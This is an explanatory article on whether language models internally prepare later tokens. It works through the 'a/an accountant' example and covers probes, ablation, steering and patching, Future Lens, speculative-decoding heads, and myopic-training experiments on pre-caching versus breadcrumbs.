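# Evidence that language models plan ahead for tokens they will later generate

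## What would it mean for a model that writes one token at a time to plan ahead?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token at a time. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In each run, called a forward pass, the model does a fixed amount of computation to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Yet the resulting text often looks as though the model had prepared it. Lines end in rhymes, and articles agree with the nouns that follow them. Since about 2023, several research groups have examined the numbers inside these models to find out whether a later word is in some sense already represented there before the model writes it, and whether it influences the words that come before it.

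Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that receives "Someone who handles financial records is" and should continue with "an accountant". English puts "an" before a vowel sound, so the choice of article depends on a noun that the model has not yet written. A model with no information about the noun would do best to write "a", the more common article, and would then have to find a noun that fits, perhaps "bookkeeper".

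### How a transformer keeps something for later

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes the two main components: multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process information within one token position, and attention, which moves information between positions. Each component adds its result to the vector at each position, so the vectors accumulate information as they pass through the layers.

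The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. In large models it commonly has several thousand numbers. The model computes its prediction directly from only one hidden state, the one at the last position after the last layer. It multiplies this vector by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, which gives every token a score, and then converts the scores into probabilities.

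Each layer has many attention heads, which copy information between positions. At each position, a head compares that position with itself and every earlier one, gives each a weight, and adds a weighted mixture of their information to the current position. Positions never receive information from later ones. *Some intuitions about transformers* (Arora, 2022) describes a simple example from the small model GPT-2, a head that attends to the token immediately before the current one. After that head has acted, each position also carries information about the previous token, so heads in the next layer can get information about both tokens by attending to a single position.

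If every word counts as one token, the model finishes the accountant sentence in two forward passes. In the first pass, it computes hidden states at six positions, from "Someone" to "is", and uses the state at "is" to predict "an". In the second pass, the text has seven tokens. The states at the first six positions stay the same because they can't depend on later tokens, and most software stores what it needs of them instead of computing them again. At the new position, "an", attention can draw on the states at all six earlier positions at every layer. So if the state at "is" contained information about accountants beyond what was needed to choose the article, that information is still available when the model predicts the noun.

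A model can therefore prepare a word without a separate memory if its hidden states hold more information than the next prediction uses and its attention heads retrieve the extra information later. The architecture allows this but doesn't guarantee it. At "an", the model might equally look back at "financial records" and work out the noun from scratch, and the finished sentence would look the same.

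This kind of preparation does not appear in the text. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call planning implicit when its representations lie in the hidden states and explicit when the model writes them out, for example by first writing a note that the answer is "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen call implicit planning "latent". Researchers disagree about why training would produce such states. One possible explanation, pre-caching, is that a model computes something early because it will help later. Another, the breadcrumbs hypothesis, is that information that serves the present token also happens to be useful later.

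### Four claims under one word

A report that a model "planned" a word can rest on any of four claims, and they call for different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the later word is predictable from a hidden state. From the hidden state at "is" alone, a researcher can predict "accountant", two tokens later, more often than word frequencies alone would allow. Hanna and Ameisen use two imaginary models to show why this falls short of planning. One always writes the same token, so anyone can predict its output a hundred tokens ahead from any hidden state, or without one. The other writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Its state at "4" determines that the token three places later will be 10, but the model only ever has to add two. It need not represent 10 in advance for a researcher to work out that 10 is coming. The accountant sentence has the same problem. A hidden state that encoded only "financial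 records", and not "accountant", would support the same guess, because any reader of English who sees "someone who handles financial records" will think of accountants.

A stronger claim is that the hidden state causes the later word. If so, the model represents "accountant" at "is", and if a researcher removes that representation, the model no longer writes "accountant". In Hanna and Ameisen's example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing that representation may prevent it from writing "Austin" after "is". But one can predict "is" without knowing the capital of Texas, so the Austin representation probably plays no part in choosing "is", even if it causes the model to write "Austin" later.

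In the accountant sentence, the word between "is" and "accountant" depends on the noun. The claim that a representation also shapes the intervening words therefore means that the "accountant" representation at "is" causes the model to write "an". A correct "an" isn't enough to show this, because the model could have learned from its training text that descriptions of this sort tend to continue with "an", without using a representation of any noun. The test is whether the model writes "a" instead of "an" when the representation of "accountant" is removed.

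The strongest claim is that the model selected the word from alternatives, such as "bookkeeper" and "auditor", that also fit the description. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) describes a good planner as forward-looking, meaning that its present steps serve longer-term objectives, and branch-aware, meaning that it keeps several plausible continuations and compares them before committing to one. The accountant sentence would show branch-awareness if the state at "is" held both "accountant" and "bookkeeper" and the model selected one of them before it wrote the article.

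Selecting a plan would mean that "accountant" and "bookkeeper" compete at "is", before the model has to write either. This is easy to confuse with competition between next tokens, which always occurs because the model gives each possible next token a probability, including "an" and "a". Finding both nouns in the hidden state would show only that both were present, since the state may hold a blend of likely outcomes that the model never compares. Better evidence would be that suppressing "accountant" causes "bookkeeper", already present in the state, to take its place and leads the model to write "a". Chance can also select the noun. If the program that draws tokens happens to pick "a", the sentence will probably end in "bookkeeper" or something like it, even if "accountant" was stronger at "is".

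The four claims are ordered by how much a researcher has to show, though selection does not strictly require an effect on the words in between. For example, a model could weigh "Austin" against "Houston" at "Texas" and write "is" either way.

### Forward and backward planning

Lindsey and colleagues described Claude as planning forward, by considering well in advance what it might write, and backward, by working from a goal to the words that lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen turned these descriptions into conditions for a model that is given n input tokens and has an internal representation of a token or concept t. Forward planning occurs if the representation causes the model to output t at some position n + k, where k is greater than 1. Backward planning occurs if the representation causes the model to output a context that licenses t. They call this latent planning only when both conditions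 hold. The bound on k excludes the next token, which every model already predicts. In the accountant sentence, n is 6, "an" is at position 7 and "accountant" is at position 8, so k is 2, the smallest value that counts.

Maar and colleagues define the same two terms differently. In their usage, a model plans forward when it creates representations at earlier positions "that encode properties of goal token(s) at later positions", and it plans backward when it uses those representations to generate the tokens in between. Neither definition requires an effect on the goal word. They require one only for successful planning, in which the representations play a causal part in producing the goal tokens and the intermediate tokens make the goal tokens more likely.

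The two accounts disagree about failed plans. Suppose the state at "is" represents "accountant", but the program happens to draw "a" and the sentence ends in "bookkeeper". Under Maar and colleagues' definitions, the model planned forward and the plan failed. Under Hanna and Ameisen's, the representation does not count as a plan because it did not cause the output in that run. People abandon plans all the time, which is a point in favor of definitions that allow for failed plans. But "encodes properties of a later token" is close in meaning to "the later token is predictable", and on a loose reading the counting model's state at "4" would qualify. The causal sense of forward planning is safer, and a hidden state with no demonstrated effect is better described as containing readable information about the future.

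They also differ on whether the words in between must license the planned word or raise its likelihood. Licensing a noun means allowing it, as "an" allows "accountant" but rules out "bookkeeper", whereas raising its likelihood is a matter of degree. Hanna and Ameisen concede that licensing is hard to quantify, because a context may license one word or many; "an" suits "engineer" and "artist" just as well. They differ less on the goal. For Maar and colleagues, the goal can consist only of properties, so a state that encoded just "a profession beginning with a vowel sound" would be a forward plan, and it would be enough to get the article right. Whether that state is a "concept" in Hanna and Ameisen's sense is debatable.

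Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, had earlier set another standard, which contrasts planning with improvisation. A model improvises if it chooses the target word only when it writes it. Their test concerns a single feature, a direction in the hidden states that responds to one recognisable thing. The future token must be among those whose scores the feature raises most. The researchers then subtract the feature and let the model write on. The model counts as planning only if the subtraction changes the next token, changes at least one token between that one and the target, and removes the target from the output.

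This requirement is looser than licensing because any change in between counts, whether or not the original word suited the target. Taken literally, though, the accountant sentence can never meet it, because there is no token between "an" and "accountant". "An experienced accountant" would be eligible. Nainani and colleagues also allow a verdict of "can't say" when the target word already appears in the prompt, since the feature may then reflect attention to a word the model has read, and when the subtraction reduces the output to nonsense.

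### What a probe can show

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read something from hidden states. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, use linear probes of a standard form, softmax(Wh + b), where h is the hidden state, W and b are a matrix and a vector adjusted in training, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities over the vocabulary. For the accountant sentence, researchers would run the language model on many descriptions of professions, save the hidden state at "is" each time, and note which noun the model went on to write. They would then test the probe on examples it was not trained on. A good score means little without a baseline, such as a guess from word frequencies or the same probe at other positions. Ma and Rui use the term "planning-compatible representation" only where the later word is substantially easier to read at one position than at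 others.

Accuracy on such a test shows that the state contains the information in a form the probe can extract, but not that the model uses it. Ma and Rui point out that if attention at some position happens to weigh an informative earlier word heavily, the hidden state there will contain information about that word even if no later computation uses it. Some of the accuracy may also come from the probe itself, since a flexible probe can learn that financial records go with accountants, or memorise its training labels. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues list further criticisms from the literature: scores depend on the probe's capacity, the amount of data and the training settings, and a high score can come from superficial cues in the context. A low score doesn't prove that the information is absent, since a linear probe misses whatever the model stores in a form that no linear function can read.

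There are ways to do without a trained probe. Nainani and colleagues multiply a feature's direction by the model's own output matrix and look at which tokens it promotes, a technique called the logit lens. They list among their working assumptions that a feature which raises the score of a word is related to that word. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compress groups of hidden states into a small set of discrete codes and count how often each code A for the text so far occurs together with each code B for the text to come. From the counts they estimate the mutual information,

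I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log( p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ),

which is zero when the two are independent and grows as knowledge of one reduces uncertainty about the other. They use it only to compare conditions with each other, and do not treat it as a direct measure of planning. Hanna and Ameisen's imaginary models show why that caution is sensible. The model that always writes the same token scores zero, because its future holds no uncertainty to reduce. A model that counts by twos from a varying starting number would score high, and it plans nothing.

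### What interventions can show

To test whether a model uses the information present in a hidden state, researchers change that state while the model is running and observe the output. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) compares this method to neuroscientists altering activity in one part of a brain. The method has three common forms.

Ablation tests whether a feature is necessary by removing it. Researchers usually find features with a transcoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses an MLP's computation as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given input. A researcher finds the features for "accountant" at "is", sets them to zero, and lets the forward pass continue. If "an" turns into "a", the features seem to have been necessary. But "a" is also the default, so almost any damage might push the model back to it, and the result needs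 support from other tests. Hanna and Ameisen ablate random features as a control. They also run the reverse test on cases where a model has wrongly written "a", multiplying the features for the noun by five to see whether "an" appears, which general damage would be unlikely to produce. An ablation that changes nothing is ambiguous, because the model may represent the noun in other features or at other positions.

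Lindsey and colleagues find features using a replacement model, a more interpretable copy that reproduces the original model imperfectly. Some of the internal effects of their interventions also follow from how they set up the intervention. For these reasons, they put most weight on changes in what the original model writes.

Steering adds a direction. Maar and colleagues build theirs from averages. They take many prompts that lead to one outcome and many that lead to another, average the hidden states at a chosen position and layer within each group, and subtract:

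steering vector = 1.5 × (mean state for the new outcome − mean state for the old outcome).

Researchers add the vector at a single token and let the model continue normally. In the accountant example, the vector points from "accountant" prompts to "bookkeeper" prompts, and adding it at "is" should make the model write "a bookkeeper". If it does, this shows, without any search for features, that a change at that one position is enough to redirect a word the model has not reached yet. It does not show that the model relies on the same direction without the intervention. The vector also contains everything else that differs on average between the two sets of prompts, and adding a large enough vector can put the model into states that no real text would produce.

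Patching replaces a model's hidden states with ones it produced on another prompt, which avoids using invented states. Suppose the model completes a second prompt, "Someone who heals sick pets is", with "a veterinarian". A researcher saves the hidden states at "is" from that run and substitutes them, at all layers, for those in the accountant run. The next token must then be "a", because the model predicts it from the replaced state, so the article is not evidence of planning. The word after it is informative, because at "a" the model can attend to both the unaltered words "financial records" and the patched states at "is". If the model writes "veterinarian", the state at "is" carried the noun. If it writes "bookkeeper", the model worked out the noun afresh from the description.

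Researchers can also patch one layer at a time to locate the effect. Ma and Rui call a position and layer a "causally active planning site" if replacing the hidden state there with one from a run with a different target substantially redirects the output towards that target. This definition concerns only the later word, so a planning site is evidence of forward planning but leaves open whether the model plans backward. If patching one site fails to redirect the output, that is weak evidence against a plan, since information from earlier positions may reach the later word without passing through the patched one.

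Backward planning needs a further test, because even if an intervention changes the words in between, those words may not suit the planned word. Maar and colleagues work with rhyming couplets, where the first line sets the sound on which the second should end. They take a second line that the model has written, delete its last word, hide the first line, and ask the model to fill the gap. If the model gives the right rhyme more often than it would by chance, the remaining words must lead towards it. The same test on the accountant sentence would hide the description and keep only "is an". "Accountant" should then appear somewhat more often than it does after "is a", but so should every other noun that begins with a vowel sound. A single article narrows down the planned word very little, which is a reason to test longer stretches of text as well.

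## Can words several positions ahead be read from a hidden state?

The easiest of the four claims to test is that a later word can be predicted from a hidden state. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked whether a single state, taken from one layer at one token position, holds enough information to predict tokens two or more positions ahead. They knew of no earlier work that had focused on this question. They tested GPT-J-6B, an openly available model with six billion parameters, 28 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state.

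Pal and colleagues' main example is the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", which GPT-J continues with "New York City". GPT-J predicts "New" directly from the hidden state at "in". They asked whether that state also contains "York", two tokens ahead, and "City", three tokens ahead. It doesn't have to, because GPT-J could look back at "Madison Square Garden" after reading "New" and work out the rest of the name then.

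### Four ways to read a later token

The most direct method is a linear probe, which takes the hidden state at one token and outputs a score for each token in the model's vocabulary (50,400 for GPT-J). Pal and colleagues trained a separate probe on GPT-J for each layer and each distance from one to four tokens ahead. The target was GPT-J's own later prediction. For example, given the state at "in", the probe for two tokens ahead is right if it gives "York" when GPT-J would write "in New York", even if the source text says something else.

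Another linear map aims at a hidden state instead of a word. From the state at "in" in some layer, it estimates the state that GPT-J will have in its last layer one position later, after it has read "New":

estimated state at "New", layer 28 = f(state at "in", layer l).

GPT-J's own output matrix then converts the estimate into token scores, and "York" should score highest. Because this matrix already turns states into words, the map does not have to learn the vocabulary. This method did only marginally better than the direct probe, and only in layers close to the last.

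Because linear maps can miss information, Pal and colleagues also used GPT-J itself to decode the hidden state. They ran it on the Madison Square Garden prompt and saved the state at "in" from one layer. Then they ran it on one of four generic, unrelated prompts, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", replaced the last token's state at the same layer with the saved one, and let the model continue. Nothing in the unrelated prompt leads to "New York City", so if GPT-J writes it, the information must have come from the transplanted state. This is patching, except that the two prompts are unrelated.

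A generic prompt may be bad at drawing the information out. In the method that worked best, Pal and colleagues replaced the words of the prompt with ten vectors, using a separate set for each layer and keeping GPT-J's own weights frozen. They trained the vectors to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between GPT-J's predictions after the transplant and its predictions in the original run.

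Both kinds of transplant use information that the linear maps lack. Before comparing predictions for "York", Pal and colleagues add "New" to the receiving prompt, so GPT-J predicts "York" from both the transplanted state and the token "New". A linear map predicts "York" from the state at "in" alone.

### How far to trust the accuracy figures

Pal and colleagues trained the linear maps on 100,000 token positions from the Pile, an 825-gigabyte text collection, and the learned prompts on 10,000 of these. They tested every method on another 1,000 positions. For the token two ahead, the learned prompt matched GPT-J's top choice more than 48% of the time when the transplanted state came from a middle layer. A baseline that used only word-pair counts from 900,000 documents matched it 20.1% of the time. In layer 14, where the learned prompt did best, the linear maps matched it about a quarter of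 the time and the generic prompts about a fifth, so the evidence comes mostly from the learned prompt.

Accuracy rose steeply with GPT-J's confidence in its next token. The learned prompt got the token after that right in 26% of cases when confidence was below 30%, 57% when it was between 30% and 60%, 77% when it was between 60% and 90%, and 95% when it was higher. Pal and colleagues therefore suggest using the method as a viewing tool and trusting its output where the model is confident. For the prompt "Marty McFly from", they decoded the hidden state at "from" in every layer. In the early layers the decoded text starts with places such as Australia or Boston, and by layer 25 it reads "Back to the Future".

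The choice of test positions probably inflates these numbers. Pal and colleagues sampled only positions where GPT-J predicted the next token correctly. These positions are easier than average, and the tokens just after them are likely to be easier too, because predictable stretches of text, such as fixed phrases, tend to run on for several tokens. For example, once a text has reached "located in New", a table of word pairs is enough to predict "York". Pal and colleagues found that multi-token names did not explain their result, since accuracy on them was 44%, 42% and 37% at two, three and four tokens ahead, similar to the rest or slightly lower. But names are only one kind of fixed sequence. Of the tokens two ahead in the test set, 18% were lowercase fragments without a preceding space, such as "itability", which mostly finish a word already begun, and 17% were punctuation. GPT-J may also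 have memorised some of the test passages, because its training text came from the Pile too.

The word-pair baseline also doesn't show how much of the 48% comes from the hidden state. Even without a transplant, GPT-J reading ten trained vectors and the word "New" should predict better than a table of word pairs. A fairer baseline would use the same learned prompt and added token without the transplanted state. Transplants at the last layer come close to this, because no attention head reads the output of layer 28, so a change there can affect only the next token. This complicates another of Pal and colleagues' conclusions, that information about later tokens sits mainly in the middle layers while information about the next token peaks at the end. With transplants, accuracy on later tokens has to fall towards the last layer, whatever the late states contain.

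### Ordinary text in larger models

Ma and Rui ran a simpler test on three larger models, Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B. They had each model continue 1,200 passages from the Pile by always choosing its most probable token, then trained linear probes to predict the token k positions ahead. A prediction counted as correct if the right token was among the probe's five best guesses. Accuracy fell steadily as k grew, and at eight tokens it was no better than guessing from word frequencies at every layer of all three models. Counting only the single best guess gave the same result.

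Ma and Rui ran this test as a control for their rhyme experiments, in which the last word of a couplet, on average eight tokens past the line break, proved far easier to read. The test is less conclusive about how far ahead words can be read from ordinary hidden states. Each probe has one weight for every pair of a vocabulary token and a number in the hidden state, or 0.8 to 1.4 billion weights in these models, but they fitted the probes to only 1,000 passages, roughly 100,000 tokens. Probes fitted to so little data are likely to miss faint information, so the states may hold more information about the word eight tokens ahead than the probes could extract. Coarser properties of a whole response may also be readable further ahead than exact words, which are harder to predict.

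The slow decline in *Future Lens*, from 44% to 37% over three tokens for names, is compatible with the faster decline for Ma and Rui's probes. With a transplant, GPT-J has read all the tokens in between by the time it predicts the fourth, while Ma and Rui's probes had to predict the later token directly from one state.

An average over ordinary text can hide places where the next words are unusually easy to read. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, found one just before "a" and "an". Using Wikipedia sentences, they fitted Pal and colleagues' map to a future hidden state in three newer models with between one and three billion parameters. They then tried to recover the word after the article from the state the model uses to choose the article. In the late layers, the right word was among the map's five best guesses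 about 90% of the time, far more often than at randomly chosen tokens. Kim and Lee kept only cases in which the model predicted both the article and the next word correctly, which raises the 90%, but this can't account for the gap because they applied the same filter to the random tokens. The next word may be easier to read before an article because the model can't choose the article reliably without some information about that word, as in the accountant sentence.

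### Decoding heads that draft several tokens

Engineers exploit the same short-range predictability to make models faster. To write one token, a large model must read all its weights from memory, and much of the hardware sits idle meanwhile. In speculative decoding, a small add-on drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one forward pass, since it computes a next-token prediction at every position anyway. It works through the draft from left to right and keeps each token with probability

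min(1, p / q),

where p is the probability that the large model gives the token and q the probability that the add-on gave it. At the first rejection, the large model supplies a token of its own and discards the rest of the draft. This rule leaves the distribution of the final text exactly as it would have been, so a poor draft costs time and nothing else.

The add-ons closest to *Future Lens* are Medusa heads, small networks that all read the model's last-layer state at the current position. One head predicts the token two ahead, another the token three ahead, and so on. In *Accelerating OpenPangu Inference on NPU via Speculative Decoding*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) attached such heads to a seven-billion-parameter model without changing its weights. Each head was therefore in effect a probe, since it could use only what the model's hidden states already held. The head for the token two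 ahead was right 74.6% of the time, and the one for three ahead 54.1%.

Those figures depend heavily on the training data. Dai and colleagues got 62.4% and 42.0% with 2,000 samples of public chat text. They got the higher numbers with 50,000 samples built from the model's own answers. These samples kept the model's special formatting tokens, such as those that mark where an answer starts and ends, so some of what the heads predict well is probably formatting.

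In use, the large model accepts only one or two drafted tokens per round on average. *Adaptive Multi-Token Prediction* (Anand, Parwani and Cao, 2026) ran six Medusa heads on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the model accepted 33% of the drafted tokens on school mathematics problems and 22% on competition problems. Each round produced an average of 2.99 tokens on the school problems and 2.34 on the competition problems. One token in each round comes from the large model itself, so the heads contributed about 2 tokens on the school problems and 1.3 on the competition problems.

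Part of the difficulty is that all the heads make their predictions before the model has chosen its next token. Galron, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving Tail-Augmented Speculative Drafting with Hidden State Mixing and Gradient Detach* that different choices of that token lead to different continuations, and the heads can't determine which one to follow. Anand and colleagues add that heads can give exactly the right probabilities at each position and still produce bad drafts. Suppose a state makes "New York" and "Los Angeles" equally likely. One head correctly gives "New" and "Los" a probability of one half each, and the next does the same for "York" and "Angeles". If each head draws its token independently, half of the drafts will be "New Angeles" or "Los York".

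Newer add-ons avoid this by reading the chosen token before they predict the next one. *Efficient and Robust Drafting with Multi-Token Prediction* (Galgani, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such add-on made Google's Gemma 4 models up to 3.1 times faster, and lists DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GLM-4.5 among models with similar designs. Accuracy still drops with distance. Galron and colleagues measured acceptance rates of 84%, 63% and 45% for the first three tokens drafted by the add-on DeepSeek released for its V4-Pro model.

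These systems are weaker evidence about what a single hidden state contains. Gemma's add-on also attends to what the large model has stored for every earlier position. When developers train an add-on together with the large model, as DeepSeek does, the training changes the large model's hidden states. Those states may then contain more information about later tokens than they would if the model had been trained only to predict the next token.

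Goel, Gagrani and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing*, drafted tokens with unmodified Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, without any training. They put a placeholder vector, the average of the prompt's token vectors, where the unknown next token would go, and had the model predict what follows it. The drafts beat those of other methods that need no training. The experiment shows that a model can often predict the token after next without seeing the next one. But the placeholder gets its own pass through every layer, with access to the whole prompt, so the experiment leaves open whether any single state already contained that token.

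### From readable to used

This evidence supports the weakest of the four claims. Over a few tokens, later words are often predictable from a hidden state, especially where the text is constrained or the model is confident. The transplants show that the state at "in" can supply the rest of the name when a suitable prompt elicits it, because the unrelated prompt gives GPT-J no other source for "York". In the original text, GPT-J can also look back at "Madison Square Garden". Pal and colleagues did not ablate this information from the state in the original run, so their results leave open whether GPT-J relies on it there.

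Kim and Lee did intervene in the original text. They found a direction that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from words beginning with a consonant sound. Using their map in reverse, they translated this direction into the hidden state from which the model chooses the article. Then they set the state's component along it to the average value for the opposite article. At the layers where this worked best, the model's top choice switched between "a" and "an" in roughly 84% to 90% of cases. They conclude that the model predicts the next word and uses its sound to pick the article.

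Kim and Lee's test does not exclude a simpler explanation. A state that is about to produce "an" is itself good evidence that the next word begins with a vowel, and the map could have gained accuracy by learning this. The reversed direction would then amount to "write 'an'", and pushing the state along it would switch the article without involving any noun. The effect was strongest in late layers, where the choice of article is nearly final, but this fits either explanation. Kim and Lee counted only changes to the article. If the state holds a forecast of a particular noun, replacing that forecast with another noun should change both the article and the noun the model then writes.

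## Why would training on the next token make a model prepare for later ones?

Pal and colleagues could decode "York" and "City" from GPT-J's hidden state at "in", before GPT-J had written "New". Yet developers train such models only to predict the next token, which at "in" is "New". Training might still put "York" there because of how it corrects a model's errors.

### How a later error changes an earlier computation

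A model's weights are the numbers that determine its computations. During training, the model reads real text and, at each position, assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of this probability, so a higher probability gives a smaller loss. Training adds up the losses at all positions and computes the gradient of the total, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the total. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

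Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, worked out which parts of this gradient could teach a model to prepare. They imagine that the model has a separate copy of its weights at each position. Take the three tokens "in", "New" and "York", where the right predictions are "New", "York" and "City", and call the copies θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃. The total loss is

ℓ = ℓ₁(θ₁) + ℓ₂(θ₁, θ₂) + ℓ₃(θ₁, θ₂, θ₃).

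The loss at "York" depends on all three copies because attention at "York" reads the hidden states that the model computed at "in" and "New". The loss at "in" depends only on θ₁, since no position receives information from later ones. The gradient therefore has six terms that can differ from zero:

| | Loss at "in" | Loss at "New" | Loss at "York" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation at "in" | ∂ℓ₁/∂θ₁ | ∂ℓ₂/∂θ₁ | ∂ℓ₃/∂θ₁ |
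| Computation at "New" | 0 | ∂ℓ₂/∂θ₂ | ∂ℓ₃/∂θ₂ |
| Computation at "York" | 0 | 0 | ∂ℓ₃/∂θ₃ |

Real transformers use the same weights at every position, so training updates those weights using the sum of all six terms. The three diagonal terms improve the computation at each position for its own next token. The other three, which Wu and colleagues call off-diagonal, adjust an earlier computation to reduce a later loss. For example, the term ∂ℓ₃/∂θ₁ pushes the computation at "in" to make "City" easier to predict two positions later, whether or not this helps predict "New".

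So training on next tokens can reward preparation, but that doesn't mean preparation explains what Pal and colleagues found. Under pre-caching, the state at "in" contains information about "York" and "City" because the off-diagonal terms trained the model to put it there, even if it doesn't help predict "New". Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model works out that the answer is New York City because that is the best way to predict "New", and the state therefore also contains information about the rest of the name.

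To separate the two explanations, Wu and colleagues drop the off-diagonal terms, a method they call myopic training. When attention reads a hidden state from an earlier position, they replace that state with a copy that blocks gradients. The computation at "York" can still use the state at "in", and can learn to use it better, because the weights that read it are part of the computation at "York". But the loss at "York" can't change what the model computes at "in". A myopic model can therefore follow breadcrumbs, but its training doesn't reward pre-caching.

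The cost of this restriction is the myopia gap:

myopia gap = lowest loss of a myopic model − lowest loss of any model with the same architecture.

Wu and colleagues take a small gap as support for breadcrumbs and a large one as evidence of pre-caching, and they stress that either result depends on the architecture and the data together. They also prove that gradient descent without the off-diagonal terms leads to a myopic model, one whose weights are the best possible for the present tokens given the past hidden states. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have, so it motivates the approach for real models but doesn't guarantee the same result.

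The gap can also be small when an ordinary model prepares a great deal. Without preparation, later positions do worse, but earlier positions do better because they work only on their own next token, and these two effects can nearly cancel. Wu and colleagues therefore define a second quantity, the local myopia bonus. They freeze an ordinary model's hidden states, then train another model of the same design to predict only the next token, using the frozen states for all past positions. The bonus is how much lower the new model's loss is than the ordinary model's. A large bonus would mean that the ordinary model gives up accuracy on the present token to help with later ones.

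### A task that rewards preparation

Wu and colleagues first tested whether a transformer can learn to pre-cache at all. In their artificial task, the model receives two numbers at each of 64 positions: a random number xₙ from a bell curve, and a coin flip zₙ that equals 1 with probability p. The target is

yₙ = xₙ, if zₙ = 0;
yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀), if zₙ = 1.

The value sin(10xₙ) is never any use for predicting yₙ. It can only help at one of the next ten positions, and only if the coin gives 1 there. A transformer with two layers could solve the task in two ways:

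| | Pre-caching algorithm | Brute-force algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | compute sin(10xₙ) and store it | compute nothing |
| Layer 2, attention | read the ten previous sines | read the ten previous x values |
| Layer 2, MLP | if zₙ = 1, output their sum; otherwise xₙ | if zₙ = 1, compute ten sines and output their sum; otherwise xₙ |

The brute-force algorithm has to fit a complicated function of ten variables into a single MLP because it computes nothing in advance. The pre-caching algorithm spreads the work over the earlier positions, so each position needs to compute only one sine.

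Wu and colleagues trained models on the task with and without the off-diagonal terms. They divided each loss by p because the hard target occurs in only a fraction p of positions. A model that always outputs zero has a normalized loss of 1.26.

| Training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

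The myopic models did barely better than always answering zero. The ordinary model learned to compute sines in advance even in the rarest case, p = 0.01, where the chance that a given sine will be needed in the next ten positions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10%.

Probes supported this account. In the ordinary models, a linear probe could read sin(10xₙ) from the state at position n after the first layer, but could read the earlier sines there only after the second. The probe couldn't have computed the sine itself, because x and sin(10x) have practically zero correlation, and a linear probe can use nothing else. This makes the evidence cleaner than probing evidence from language, where a probe can often guess the later word from the context.

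The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce pre-caching under favourable conditions. The first layer isn't needed for anything else, so computing the sine in advance doesn't make the current prediction worse. In text, the model must also use the same limited computation to predict the next token at every position.

Wu and colleagues found a more natural case when they trained models with GPT-2's architecture to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. On products of a four-digit and an eight-digit number, the ordinary model was right 99% of the time and the myopic one 26%. They also trained both kinds of model on numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to a length of either five or ten. Padding adds positions where the next token is trivial to predict, so the model can use the forward pass for other computation. The ordinary model did better with the longer padding. The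 myopic model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%, perhaps because the extra zeros only made it harder for attention to find the relevant digits.

### How much ordinary text depends on it

The language experiments gave a much smaller effect. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 4.6 million passages from a reading-comprehension dataset, cut to 64 tokens each. They compared four versions:

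| Version of GPT-2 | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Next-token model reading the ordinary model's frozen past states | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, so the myopic model gave the right token about 11% less probability on a typical prediction. The local myopia bonus is only 0.02, so preparing for later tokens made the ordinary model very little worse at predicting the present one. On longer texts from a collection of books, the myopic model did better than the ordinary one at the start of a sequence but fell behind as the sequence went on.

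These numbers favour breadcrumbs. Access to earlier positions lowered the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one, so about 94% of the benefit remained without any pressure to prepare. But that 94% includes the benefit of rereading earlier words, as a model might look back at "financial records" when it needs a noun, because the version without access to earlier positions couldn't do that either. The experiment doesn't separate this rereading from the reuse of computed features.

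An average over all tokens can also hide planning, because most tokens need no preparation. If a model prepared only the last word of a poem's line, or only the noun after "a" or "an", the benefit could be large at those tokens but barely change the average. The experiment used 64-token passages, so it couldn't detect preparation over longer distances.

Wu and colleagues then tested whether model size matters, using the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters up, the gap in loss grew with size. They concluded that pre-caching is no longer negligible in the larger models.

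The Pythia result is harder to interpret than the GPT-2 one, because Wu and colleagues lacked the data to train the larger models from scratch. They took the published models, which had already had ordinary training, and gave them further ordinary or myopic training on ten million short passages. The measured gap could be too small, because the myopic versions started with whatever preparation the original training had taught them. It could also be too large if the additional training was too brief for a big model to adapt to the new objective. The trend is suggestive, and since 2.8 billion parameters is far below the size of the models in which researchers later reported planning, we can infer little about those models from the small gap in GPT-2.

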